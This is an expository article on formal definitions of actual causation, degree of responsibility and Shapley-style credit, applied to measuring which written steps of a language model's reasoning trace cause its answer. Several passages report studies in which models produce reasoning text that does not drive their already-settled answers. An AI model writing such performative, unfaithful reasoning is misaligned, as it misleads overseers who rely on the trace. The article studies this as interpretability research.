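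Now suppose that the causal model describes how the trace was written, and that the language model would have written s5 only if both s1 and s2 were present. Removing either s1 or s2 also removes s5, and the answer fails, so s1 and s2 are each but-for causes. Under the 2015 version, s5 is no longer part of any cause, because any conjunction that includes s5 and breaks the answer also includes s1 or s2, either of which is enough to break it alone. The 2005 version still counts s5 as a cause, because the answer would depend on s5 if s1 were absent but s5 were still present. So Halpern's theorem does not hold in reverse, and deletion and resampling can give different correct answers about the same step.

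Restricting each step to two values can also change which steps count as causes. Halpern describes two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, where 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. Under the older versions, whether the smaller dump is a cause depends on what the larger polluter could have done. If the larger polluter could dump only 0 or 100 kilograms, the smaller dump makes no difference in either case, so it is not a cause. If the larger polluter could also have dumped 50, the smaller dump would then have determined whether the fish died, so it counts as a cause. Corruption experiments introduce intermediate values of this kind, because a step can be present, absent or present with a mistake.

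### How the versions are related in general

Eiter and Lukasiewicz and, independently, Hopkins proved that in the 2001 version a cause is always a single event. Halpern and Pearl believed that the same was true of their 2005 version, but Halpern later found a counterexample in which two scanners record a vote. The two recordings together are a cause of a candidate's victory, though neither is a cause alone. Halpern also proved that a cause is always a single event when no other variable affects the possible causes. Steps in a deletion experiment meet that condition, so under the 2005 version any cause among them is a single step.

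The 2015 version is also closely related to the older idea of sufficiency. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) constructs twelve definitions of causation based on different notions of sufficiency and shows that one of them is equivalent to the 2015 version. None of the twelve is equivalent to either of the two earlier versions.

Checking a proposed cause is also easier under the 2015 version. The 2005 version requires finding a contingency and then verifying that the outcome survives every part of it. Halpern shows that the 2015 version removes this second layer of search, though checking remains hard in the worst case. For a pair of steps, three deletions are enough: each step alone, then both. A set of *k* steps takes 2^*k* − 1 deletions, or *k* + 1 if the reader is monotone. A set of four therefore takes fifteen or five, but finding the right set to check is much harder than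 checking it.

### Degree of responsibility

The definition so far treats causation as all or nothing. Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. No single vote made the difference, but under the older versions all eleven votes are causes, just as each winning vote is in a 6–5 election. To tell these cases apart, Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an event's *degree of responsibility* as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the fewest other changes needed before the outcome depends on that event. After an 11–0 win, five other voters must switch before one more switch would change the winner, so each voter's degree is 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each of the six winning voters has degree 1. An event that isn't a cause has degree 0. "Responsibility" is not meant morally here, since the definition ignores intentions and what else the agent could have done.

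In the 17 × 24 trace, the answer depends on s1 once s3 is deleted. That is one other change, so *k* is 1 and s1's degree of responsibility is 1/2, as is every other step's. Chockler and Halpern used the 2001 version of the definition, in which causes are single events; *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) extends the measure to the 2005 version. With the 2005 version, the argument about *D* above implies that a step's degree of responsibility in a deletion experiment is one divided by the size of the smallest minimal breaking set that contains it.

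| Trace | Step | Smallest minimal breaking set containing it | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain | any | 1 step | 1 |
| 17 × 24, two routes | any | 2 steps | 1/2 |
| "17 × 4 = 68" written twice | either copy | 2 steps | 1/2 |
| Three separate routes of five steps | any | 3 steps | 1/3 |
| Five equal pieces of evidence, starting at −1 | any | 4 steps | 1/4 |
| Any | irrelevant step (monotone reader) | none | 0 |

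Single-step deletion can tell whether the degree is 1, but it cannot tell 1/2 from 0.

Chockler and Halpern suggest using the same number to measure fault tolerance. If no component of a system has a degree above 1/3, the system can survive any two failures, as the trace with three routes does.

The degrees are not shares of the credit, because they don't have to add up to 1. They add up to 2 in the 17 × 24 trace and to 10 in a ten-step chain. They also give little information about how a step contributes. In the trace that ends "340 + 68 = 408", the last step and s1 both have degree 1/2 in a deletion experiment, even though the last step gives the answer by itself and s1 needs s2.

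### Do permissive contingencies make too much a cause?

If contingencies may change anything, an irrelevant event can count as a cause because of a remote possibility. Halpern reports an example by Livengood in which candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Under the older versions, the seventeen who voted for A are causes of the victory and the two who voted for B are not. But if there is a third candidate, C, for whom nobody votes, B's two voters also become causes of A's victory. This is because if eight of A's supporters had voted for C, A would have led C by only 9 to 8, and one of B's voters could have produced a tie by switching to C. The 2015 version excludes this contingency because those eight people did not vote for C.

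In a second example, which is harder to dismiss, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison someone's coffee. A bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote, and the victim survives. Most people would say that the antidote did not cause the survival, but under the older versions it did, because survival would have depended on it if the coffee had been poisoned. The equation is the same as for the forest fire, since the victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, just as the forest burns if there is lightning or a match. A definition based only on the equations therefore cannot count the match as a cause of the fire without also counting the antidote as a cause of the survival.

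A checking step in a trace can work like the antidote. Suppose the first route ends with "the last digit should be 8, since 7 × 4 = 28", and the trace has no mistake for this check to catch. If there had been a mistake, the reader would have needed the check to get the right answer. If the model includes a variable for that possible mistake, the check is a cause under the older versions of the definition. Under the newest version, it is part of a cause, together with the absence of the mistake. A deletion experiment has no such variable, because it removes steps and never inserts mistakes, so the check may be irrelevant there. Most of the re-checking that Kang and colleagues studied left the first answer unchanged, and whether it was a cause depends partly on whether the model should include mistakes that never happened.

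### The appeal to normality

To handle the antidote example, Halpern's 2008 paper adds a ranking of possible situations by how normal they are. A contingency counts only if the situation in which the outcome fails is at least as normal as what actually happened. People don't normally poison coffee, so this rule should exclude the situation with poison and no antidote, and the antidote is then not a cause.

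Psychology gives some support to this idea. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) summarises experiments in which people attributed more causal influence to abnormal events than to normal ones. But that makes normality part of how people choose and describe causes, which may not be what someone investigating traces wants to know.

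The result also depends heavily on the normality ranking. In one illustration, Halpern gives the situations "only poison" and "only antidote" the same rank. The contingency is then admissible under his rule, so the antidote remains a cause. The amendment works only if poisoning ranks as less normal, or if the two situations cannot be compared, as he suggests in 2015. He first considered admitting only situations *more* normal than the actual one, but dropped this because the outcome of a 6–5 election would then have no causes if all voting patterns were equally normal.

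Normality can help with traces that contain a mistake and its correction. All three versions count the mistake, u3, as a cause of the right answer, because deleting it while keeping the correction changes the answer to 391. Halpern discusses a case with the same structure, in which an assassin poisons the coffee only because a bodyguard has already added the antidote. Removing the antidote while keeping the poison would be fatal, but without the antidote the assassin would not have added the poison. Likewise, without the mistake there would have been no correction. If a correction with nothing to correct ranks as less normal than the actual trace, u3 stops being a cause, while u1, u2 and u4 can remain causes.

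It is much less clear how to rank traces by normality in general. Ranking them by the probability that the model would write them can exclude too much, because a trace with a step missing is often less probable than the original. If every shortened trace were less normal than the full one, the amendment would exclude every deletion, and even the steps of a plain chain would no longer be causes. A useful ranking therefore needs a narrower criterion, such as whether a correction has a mistake to correct, and the investigator has to choose and defend that criterion.

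### Is part of a cause a cause?

The 2015 version avoids many strange contingencies, but it does not count s1 as a cause of the answer. It also does not count the lightning as a cause of the forest fire, though most people would. Halpern accepts this, saying that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his definition. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) adopts the convention that any member of a joint cause is itself a cause, and notes that Halpern repeatedly suggests it. With this convention, the 2015 version gives the same list of steps as the 2005 version in deletion experiments.

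The distinction between a cause and part of a cause is useful, however. If a fire needed both lightning and a match, each is a cause by itself, but if either was enough, only the two together are a cause. The older versions list the same causes in both situations, so they cannot distinguish a two-step chain from two copies of one step. When a step is only part of a cause, an investigator knows that deleting it alone will leave the answer intact, and can see from the joint cause which other steps to delete with it.

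If a trace states a result fifty times and the reader needs it only once, each statement is part of a cause. That label could seem too generous when the joint cause is so large, but each statement's degree of responsibility is only 1/50, which reflects how little depends on it.

Another difficulty is that adding detail to the model can turn part of a cause into a cause by itself. Halpern shows this for the forest fire by adding variables that record whether the fire started from the lightning only, the match only, or both. We can do the same for the trace by adding variables for "first route only", "second route only" and "both routes". Both routes were complete in the actual trace, so the two "only" variables are 0, and the 2015 version allows a contingency to hold them at 0. Deleting s1 then changes "both routes" to 0 while "second route only" stays at 0, so the answer fails and s1 is a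 cause by itself.

Halpern defends this result by arguing that someone who includes such variables cares how the outcome came about, and the lightning did affect that. For a trace, it is hard to know whether the variables correspond to anything in the reader. If nobody holds the variables fixed, the detailed model and the simple one predict the same answer for all sixteen deletions.

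## Two routes to one answer: joint causes or an unused backup

The sixteen deletions of the 17 × 24 trace show that either route was enough for the reader to answer 408, but not that the reader used both. It may have combined all four steps at the end, which would make them joint causes. Or it may have settled on 408 after s2, which would make s3 and s4 an unused backup.

### Two rocks and one bottle

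The philosopher Ned Hall has a well-known example of this difference. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's would have shattered it if she hadn't thrown, but most people would say that only Suzy's throw broke the bottle. This is *preemption*, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes as two routes that might each have produced the outcome, with only one engaged. If the rocks had hit at the same moment, each hard enough to break the bottle, it would be *overdetermination*, and the two throws would have an equal claim to be causes.

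Taking away throws doesn't distinguish the two cases:

| Who throws | If the rocks arrive together | If Suzy's rock arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| both | shatters | shatters |
| only Suzy | shatters | shatters |
| only Billy | shatters | shatters |
| neither | stays intact | stays intact |

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that both patterns mislead researchers who study neural networks by switching off one component at a time. Mueller classes the "backup heads" in language models, which take over when researchers disable other components, as preemption. Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, since components with the same effect usually add to one another. Switching off single components reveals the active cause only if the backup is imperfect, though Mueller suggests that the method would miss only the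 backup. Billy's aim is perfect, so the bottle still breaks when Suzy's throw alone is removed, and the test misses her throw too.

### Whose rock hit?

Halpern and Pearl first model the story with three variables: Suzy throws, Billy throws, and the bottle shatters. The bottle shatters if either of them throws, which is the same equation as for the forest fire, and nothing in it distinguishes Suzy from Billy. So they add two variables, "Suzy's rock hits" and "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle":

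- Suzy hits = Suzy throws
- Billy hits = Billy throws ∧ ¬(Suzy hits)
- bottle shatters = Suzy hits ∨ Billy hits

where ¬ means "not". In the actual event, "Billy hits" is 0. The 2015 version of the definition lets us hold it at 0 while removing Suzy's throw. Nothing then hits the bottle, so Suzy's throw is a cause by itself. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) uses the same contingency to show that her rock's hit is a cause too.

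Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not he throws. It is not part of a joint cause either. Removing both throws would save the bottle, but the pair is not minimal because Suzy's throw is a cause by itself, as *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) points out.

If the rocks arrive together, the variable "Billy hits" equals 1, and holding it at 1 keeps the bottle broken even without Suzy's throw. The two throws are then a joint cause, like the lightning and the match.

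The contingency in the preemption case is strange because Billy's well-aimed rock has to miss a bottle that is still standing. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) acknowledges that fixing variables in this way can seem ad hoc at first, but argues that holding everything off a path at its actual value isolates what a cause did along that path. Here the path runs from Suzy's throw through her rock to the bottle.

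### Does the modeller decide the verdict?

Under the older versions of the definition, Billy's throw is a cause in the three-variable model but not in the five-variable one, so the modeler can seem to choose the verdict. Halpern and Pearl take this worry seriously. They consider a simpler fix, in which the bottle variable records whether it shattered "as a result of" Suzy's rock or Billy's, but say this borders on cheating. They concede that a critic could say the same about their two hit variables.

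They reply with a model that tracks time. At each moment, the bottle is hit if a throw arrives and the bottle isn't already shattered, and it is shattered if it was shattered before or is hit now. These equations are the same at every moment and don't distinguish Suzy's rock from Billy's. With Suzy's throw arriving at the first moment and Billy's at the second, the definition still counts only Suzy's as a cause.

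That answers the charge of cheating in this case, but *Causation, Production, and Dependence* raises a more general objection, that the verdicts of such theories change when someone adds or removes even an inessential variable. Insisting on an accurate model may not help, because a model is accurate only relative to a space of possibilities, as McDonald argues in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*. Halpern (2014) shows in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* that adding variables one after another, without disturbing the relations among the existing ones, can make the same event alternate between cause and non-cause forever. Under suitable assumptions about which situations are normal, however, the verdict can change from "cause" to "not a cause" but never back.

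Others accept the dependence and try to constrain it. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) agree that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but the modeller must be able to defend it, and the world determines which equations are correct once the variables are chosen. Anyone who claims preemption needs a variable whose value depends on which candidate was the actual cause. In a murder trial with two shooters, this could be the side on which the bullet entered. They also suggest that new variables change the verdict only if they create a new path. The hit variables create one because Suzy's hit now prevents Billy's, whereas a variable for a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire does not. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends a similar dependence in interventionism, a theory whose causal concepts are meant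 to help people reason about what they could manipulate.

This reply seems good enough for the bottle, because a slow-motion film would show whose rock hit it, no matter who drew the model. Variables for a reasoning trace need the same kind of support. Someone has to identify the network states they represent and be able to hold those states fixed.

### Three readers with the same deletion table

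The idealised reader's description leaves open how it uses the two routes in the 17 × 24 trace. Here are three possibilities:

- The *early reader* uses the first route and turns to the second only if the first is incomplete.
- The *late reader* uses the second route and falls back on the first.
- The *combining reader* uses every complete route.

All three answer 408 in the same seven rows of the deletion table and fail in the same nine. Adding a variable for whether each route supplied the answer gives very different causes, here under the 2015 version:

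| Reader | Causes of 408 among the steps | Degree of responsibility of s1 and s2 | Degree of responsibility of s3 and s4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | s1; s2 | 1 | 0 |
| Late | s3; s4 | 0 | 1 |
| Combining | the four redundancy sets | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For the early reader, the second route did not supply the answer, so we can hold its variable at 0. Deleting s1 then leaves no answer. We didn't have to change any other variable from its actual value before deleting s1, so s1 has degree 1. Steps s3 and s4 are in the same position as Billy's throw.

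The match between causes and redundancy sets therefore depends on using a model with nothing between the steps and the answer. All three readers have {s1, s3} as a redundancy set, but s3 helped cause the answer only for the late and combining readers. Joint deletion shows that a step could affect the answer, but not that it did.

The wording of a trace can't settle this, because a model can write a derivation and not use it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes Llama 3.1 8B answering a multiple-choice science question. The probability of the correct option, measured from inside the network, stayed at 0.89 or higher through all 15 steps. But the written calculation gave 0.5 m/s instead of the correct 1.58 m/s, and the model wrote that its solution matched none of the options. Someone reading only the text would have assumed that the calculation was producing the answer.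 The paper warns that its measure may detect commitment to an answer's wording rather than knowledge of the solution.

### When the answer settles

If a model has settled on its answer by s2, that seems to favour the early reader. Scalena and colleagues look for this moment in traces that raise the model's confidence substantially. They force an answer after every sentence and find the sentence at which confidence rises most, which they call the *commitment boundary*. For gpt-oss-20b on competition-style mathematics, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model usually settled on its answer in one jump. The boundary came after 13–23% of the trace for a Gemma 4 model and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) looks for the first trial answer that matches the final one, and similarly finds that 41–52% of the tokens come after that point.

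But stopping the example after s2 is the same as deleting s3 and s4, and all three readers answer 408 in that row of the table. So an early boundary doesn't show whether the model also used the later steps.

Scalena and colleagues also changed numbers on either side of the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's traces for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer kept, changes before the boundary | Answer kept, changes after it |
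|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

They conclude that the later steps have little or no influence, but their comparison is uneven. When they corrupted the earlier part, they also removed everything after the boundary, whereas they left the earlier part intact when they corrupted the later one. Only the later part therefore had a backup, so a reader that combines both parts would probably show a gap as well. Corrupting the earlier part while keeping the later one would have been more informative.

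The 95% figure counts against a pure late reader, which should have followed the new errors more often. But only a fifth of the numbers were changed, so an intact restatement of the answer may often have survived. When half the numbers were changed, 28% of the answers changed too, so the later text had some effect. Scalena and colleagues caution that they measured only forced answers, and that the later steps may serve other purposes, such as calibrating the model's confidence.

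Evidence from inside the network could be more informative. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something from a network's activations, the numbers it computes at each position in the text. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to recognise when a model had settled on its answer. On the mathematics problems, the probes fired at the boundary or within two steps after it in 92% of gpt-oss-20b's traces and 62% of Gemma's. However, the training labels came from forced answers, so the probes learned to predict the same ambiguous quantity.

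Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict the final answer, and compared them with forced answers and with a second language model that saw only the text so far. On MMLU, the probes and forced answers identified R1's final choice well before the second model did. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. In one of these traces, R1 went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

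On harder graduate-level science questions, R1's text and its probes improved at nearly the same rate. Boppana and colleagues measured an average difference of 0.012 between the two rates, compared with 0.417 on MMLU. GPT-OSS-120B's difference was also smaller on the hard questions, but still 0.227, compared with 0.435 on MMLU. The hard questions are the better guide to redundant traces, because a model that knows its answer from the start would probably give it even with the whole trace deleted.

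Probes can show that a network's activations contain information, but not that the network uses it. Changing the activations is a stronger test of use. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict from a model's activations, before it had written any reasoning, whether it would call an external tool. Pushing the activations towards the opposite decision changed the model's behaviour in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the trace then often contained a rationalisation of the new choice. An early internal state can therefore influence a choice between actions, but the same may not be true of working out 408 from intermediate results.

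Preemption in a trace also differs from preemption in Hall's story, where the bottle can shatter only once. A model that has settled on 408 after s2 can still change its answer, and when it writes the final answer it can use every earlier position in the text.

### Where the final answer comes from

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) used small arithmetic problems, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", to find out which positions the answer draws on. The models wrote their traces in a fixed format, in this case "B = 5", then "A = 1 + 5", then "A = 6". Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each position, layer and variable. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the trace began identified A's value in 18% of problems and B's in 50%. During the trace, these figures rose to 97% for A and 100% for B. All nine models tested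 worked out both values while writing the trace. When a problem included a third variable that the answer didn't need, no probe identified its value more than 44% of the time, so Qwen may not have worked it out.

They then used *activation patching* to test whether the model used these values. This method replaces the activations at some positions with those from a different problem and checks whether the output changes to that problem's answer. Patching the trace changed the output in this way, but patching the original question had little effect. The effect came mostly from the last place where the needed information appeared. For example, the 5 in "A = 1 + 5" depended on "B = 5", but the final 6 depended on "A = 1 + 5" and not on the earlier "B = 5".

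This recency bias looks like the late reader. According to *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026), when a step is repeated, the final answer's attention (the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier positions) similarly tends to concentrate on the later occurrence, though attention scores for a single trace vary with the trace's length and structure.

Recency bias and early commitment are compatible. A model could work out 408 at s2, carry it forward, and read it from the last position that holds it. The second route's calculation might then have contributed nothing, even though the answer was read from its position. Kudo and colleagues' traces each contain only one derivation, so they don't show what happens when a second derivation reaches the same result.

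### Swapping activations at a stated step

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, apply activation patching to the individual steps that a model writes. The prompt lists facts of the form "the *r* of X is Y", using invented words so that the model cannot rely on facts it learned in training. The model has to follow a chain of two to six of these facts, stating each result as a numbered step before it answers. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used 50 problems of each length and kept the runs with the right answer in the right format, which were 224 of 250 for Qwen3-4B and 120 of 250 for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

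For each step, they made a second version of the prompt with one fact changed, so that the step gave a different word and the chain led to a different, known answer. They ran the model on this version and saved its activations at the point where it stated the new word. Then they reran the original problem up to the end of that step, replaced the activations at one layer with the saved ones, and let the model continue. They counted the swap as a success only if the model gave the predicted new answer, which is stricter than checking whether the answer changed.

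At layer 8 of 36, the main layer reported, swapping activations in Qwen3-4B produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time. Putting the same activations at a random position did so 11.3% of the time, and swapping after the model had answered never did. The effect disappeared by layer 20, which suggests that the model had already used the step by then.

They also ran the usual behavioural test on the same problems, replacing the word in the written step and letting the model continue. This produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. Among matched cases, 111 changed only when the text was edited and 14 only when the activations were swapped. The gap between the two methods was largest on the easiest problems, shrinking from 20.2 points at two lookups to 6.6 at six. With swapped activations, Qwen3-1.7B reached only 54.8% overall, falling from 68.4% at two lookups to 29.7% at six, while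 Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79%.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the stated steps. Part of the gap between text editing and activation swapping may come from the swap itself. Swapping the activations of the underlying fact in the prompt, which they treat as the ceiling for their method, changed the answer only 83% of the time. Text editing scored above that ceiling. They put the steps' effect at about 96% of the ceiling, although 76.9 divided by 83 is closer to 93%. A swap at one layer also leaves the original word in place at the layers below, where later positions can still attend to it.

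The behavioural test gives the higher figure here, whereas single-step deletion gives too low a figure on a redundant trace. These results are consistent because the tasks here have a single route. Each lookup needs the previous result, so changing any step should usually change the answer. The model also rewrites every later step after the swap. Doing that at s1 in the 17 × 24 trace would discard the second route before it could act as a backup.

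### Testing a trace with two routes

A finished trace with two routes needs a different version of the experiment, which could keep all four steps in the text but replace the activations at s1 with those from a run with the corrupted step "17 × 20 = 350". A forced answer of 418 would suggest the early reader, and 408 the late reader. The combining reader should divide its probability between the two answers. Repeating the swap at s3 would check the result. But a model might handle conflicting routes differently from routes that agree.

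The closest counterpart to Halpern's contingency, which avoids the disagreement, is to delete s1 while holding the activations over s3 and s4 at their values from the full trace, much as we held "Billy hits" at 0. The early reader should then fail, and the combining reader should still answer 408. But in a real network, the activations over s3 and s4 may already contain a copy of 408 carried forward from s2. Holding them fixed would preserve that copy, so the model could still answer 408 even if it had never used the second route.

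Blocking attention could help trace such copies. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied a model that reasons in six internal steps without writing any text. Accuracy fell to 3.8% when the answer was blocked from attending to any of the six steps or the markers around them. Restoring access to only the first step raised it to 87%, only the second to 97%, and only the third to 94%. At least three steps each held nearly enough information for the answer, so, as with written steps, it is unclear which one the model normally uses.

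## How much single-step deletion leaves out

Deletion experiments can measure how much the answer depended on the whole trace and how much of that dependence single-step deletions detect, though they can't show which of two routes a reader used. In the 17 × 24 trace, single-step deletions detect none of the dependence. In other traces, the effects of deleting each step separately add up to less than the effect of deleting the whole trace, exactly that effect, or several times as much.

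### Comparing the parts with the whole

Let *N* be the set of all steps, and let *v*(*S*) be the probability of the original answer when the reader sees only the steps in *S*. The effect of the whole trace is

*W* = *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅),

where ∅ is the empty set. The single-deletion effect of step *i* is

*d*(*i*) = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* \ {*i*}).

A trace has *diminishing returns* if a step never adds more when more of the other steps are present. In symbols, whenever *A* is part of *B* and *i* is in neither,

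*v*(*A* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*A*) ≥ *v*(*B* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*B*).

Mathematicians call such a function *submodular*. With diminishing returns, the single-deletion effects never add up to more than *W*.

To prove this, number the steps from 1 to *n* and add them to an empty trace one at a time. The gains add up to *W*, because every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

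*W* = [*v*({1}) − *v*(∅)] + [*v*({1, 2}) − *v*({1})] + … + [*v*(*N*) − *v*({1, …, *n* − 1})].

When step *i* arrives, only steps 1 to *i* − 1 are present. By diminishing returns, it adds at least *d*(*i*), the amount it would add if it arrived last. Each bracket is therefore at least as large as the matching single-deletion effect, so *W* is at least as large as the sum of those effects.

The same argument works for any group of steps: the loss from deleting the group is at least the sum of the losses from deleting each step alone. *Exploring Relations among Fairness Notions in Discrete Fair Division* (2025) states this general result as a lemma that marginal losses are superadditive.

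The extreme case is a trace that contains *k* ≥ 2 copies of a step that is enough by itself. *W* is then 1 and every single-deletion effect is 0, however large *k* is. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves the same result for training data. If every kind of example appears at least twice, removing any one example has no effect, so leave-one-out scoring values each at zero.

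The sum can fall further below *W* when the steps overlap more. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026) uses a standard measure of overlap, the *total curvature* *c*, which is the largest fraction of its solo effect that any element can lose because others are present. It assumes that adding elements never does harm. Each step's single-deletion effect is then at least (1 − *c*) times its solo effect. Since the solo effects add up to at least *W*, the single-deletion effects add up to at least (1 − *c*)*W*. When the steps don't overlap, *c* is 0 and the sum equals *W*. When the trace contains copies of a step, *c* is 1 and the lower bound is 0.

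### When the sum is too large

In a chain of *n* steps that are all needed, deleting any one removes the whole effect, so *W* and every *d*(*i*) equal 1, and the single effects add up to *n* times the whole. More generally, the inequality reverses when steps add more in the presence of others, a property that *Optimal approximation for submodular and supermodular optimization with bounded curvature* (2013) calls *supermodularity*. Adding up the effects of single deletions therefore understates the total when steps can replace one another and overstates it when they need one another.

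In the 17 × 24 trace, each route works only with both of its steps, but either route can replace the other. Adding s1 to an empty trace gains nothing, while adding it to s2 produces the answer. Adding it to s2, s3 and s4 gains nothing because the other route already produces the answer.

| Trace | Whole effect | Sum of single-deletion effects |
|---|---|---|
| *k* copies of a sufficient step | 1 | 0 |
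| 17 × 24, two routes | 1 | 0 |
| Five equal pieces of evidence, starting at −1 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| "17 × 20 = 340", then "17 × 4 = 68" twice | 1 | 1 |
| Chain of *n* steps | 1 | *n* |

In the trace with "17 × 4 = 68" written twice, deleting the unrepeated step has an effect of 1, and deleting either copy alone has an effect of 0. These effects add up to the correct total only because the excess from the steps that depend on each other happens to cancel the shortfall from the copies. In a ten-step chain with one step repeated, the sum is nine times too large, and single deletion still shows no effect for either copy.

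Information theory describes this cancellation exactly, at least for two steps. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) splits the information two steps provide about the answer into four parts: what only the first provides, what only the second provides, what both provide (redundancy), and what only the combination provides (synergy). Removing one step loses its unique part and the synergy. Adding the losses from removing each step separately therefore counts the synergy twice and leaves out the redundancy, so the total information minus that sum equals redundancy minus synergy.

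In one of their toy examples, the answer is three coin flips. The first source gives the first flip, the second flip, and a scrambled version of the third. The second source gives the second flip and the key that unscrambles the third. Together they reveal three bits. Removing the first source loses two bits and removing the second loses one, so the losses add up to the full three bits even though the second flip is redundant and the third is synergistic. These quantities describe many problems as a group, so they don't give the effect of deleting a step from one particular trace.

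The size of the shortfall also depends on the scale. In the log-odds example, the single deletions account for 64% of the change in probability. On the log-odds scale they account for the whole change, since each of the five steps contributes 0.6 of the total of 3. On the log-probability scale, which Chowdhury and Manocha use in one of their measures, the figure is 39%. With exact copies, the single-deletion effects are zero on every scale, so changing the scale can't remove the shortfall.

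Chowdhury and Manocha also rescale their leave-one-out scores, setting negative ones to zero and dividing the rest by their total. This is fine for comparing steps within a trace, but the total can no longer be compared with *W*, because the rescaled scores look the same whether the originals added up to 5% or 500% of the whole effect.

### Do real systems have diminishing returns?

It isn't safe to assume that a reasoning step adds less when more steps are already present. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five AI agent components (planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection), which allowed 325 comparisons between a component's gain in a smaller set and its gain in a larger one. The gain was greater in the larger set in 183 of them, or 56%. The uncertainty interval for that share is 43% to 66%, and noise would produce a share of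 about half even if the components' gains simply added up. Liu relies more on a second measure, the ratio of gains, whose median was well below what diminishing returns require. In 18 of the 20 largest violations of diminishing returns, a component that did harm in one combination helped in another. Agent components aren't reasoning steps, but it would be surprising if steps followed diminishing returns more closely.

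Basu and Chakraborty's GSM8K figures allow a rough check for reasoning traces. Multiplying the average number of steps by the share of single deletions that changed the answer estimates the sum of the single effects. For Kimi-K2.5, 5.5 steps and 1.4% give about 0.08, compared with a gain in accuracy of 0.94 from reasoning. For MiniMax-M2.5, 11.8 steps and 28.4% give about 3.4, though *W* can never exceed 1. The check is crude because it multiplies averages and counts changed answers instead of changes in probability. But the gaps are large, and they are in opposite directions for the two models.

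### Four scores for the same step

The problem of missing credit is older than language models. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues, 2019) describes it for a group of researchers in which every paper has at least two authors from the group. Removing any one researcher leaves every paper and its citations in place, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody contributed.

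Lloyd Shapley's solution, from the early 1950s, is to build the group up one member at a time in random order and record how much each member adds on arrival. A member's *Shapley value* is the average amount it adds across all possible orders. In the 17 × 24 trace, s1 supplies the answer if s2 is already present and the second route is still incomplete, which happens when s1 arrives after {s2}, {s2, s3} or {s2, s4}. Each case occurs in 2 of the 24 possible orders, so the Shapley value of s1 is 6/24, or 1/4.

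The *Banzhaf value* gives every combination of the other steps the same weight. Adding s1 changes the outcome in the same three of the eight combinations of s2, s3 and s4, so s1's Banzhaf value is 3/8. Livshits and colleagues show that an item's Banzhaf value equals its *causal effect*, which is the difference between the expected result with the item and without it when each other item is kept or dropped by a fair coin toss.

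By symmetry, all four steps have the same scores. The degree of responsibility, which depends on the fewest other changes needed, completes the comparison.

| Score | Each step | Total | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single deletion | 0 | 0 | Does the answer change if only this step is missing? |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 2 | How close is the answer to depending on this step? |
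| Shapley value | 1/4 | 1 | What is this step's share of the whole effect? |
| Banzhaf value | 3/8 | 3/2 | How often does this step matter if a coin toss decides each of the others? |

Single deletion, Shapley and Banzhaf average the same eight gains with different weights. Single deletion puts all its weight on the case where s2, s3 and s4 are present, where s1 adds nothing. The other two also give weight to cases where the second route is incomplete, so they give s1 a nonzero score.

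Of these four scores, only the Shapley value always adds up to *W*. Shapley proved that no other score does this while also treating interchangeable members alike, giving nothing to members that never add anything, and adding correctly when two games are combined. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) describes the wider family of *semivalues*, which keep Shapley's other requirements but need not add up to *W*. An experimenter can rank steps without a fixed total, but needs one to say that a step supplied a quarter of the effect.

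These averages also separate steps that the degree of responsibility treats alike. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out that the degree depends only on the smallest relevant group, so it doesn't reflect whether a member belongs to one such group or several. In the trace s1, s2, "340 + 68 = 408", suppose the reader needs either the last step or both of the others. All three steps have degree 1/2, but the last step has a Shapley value of 2/3, while s1 and s2 have 1/6 each.

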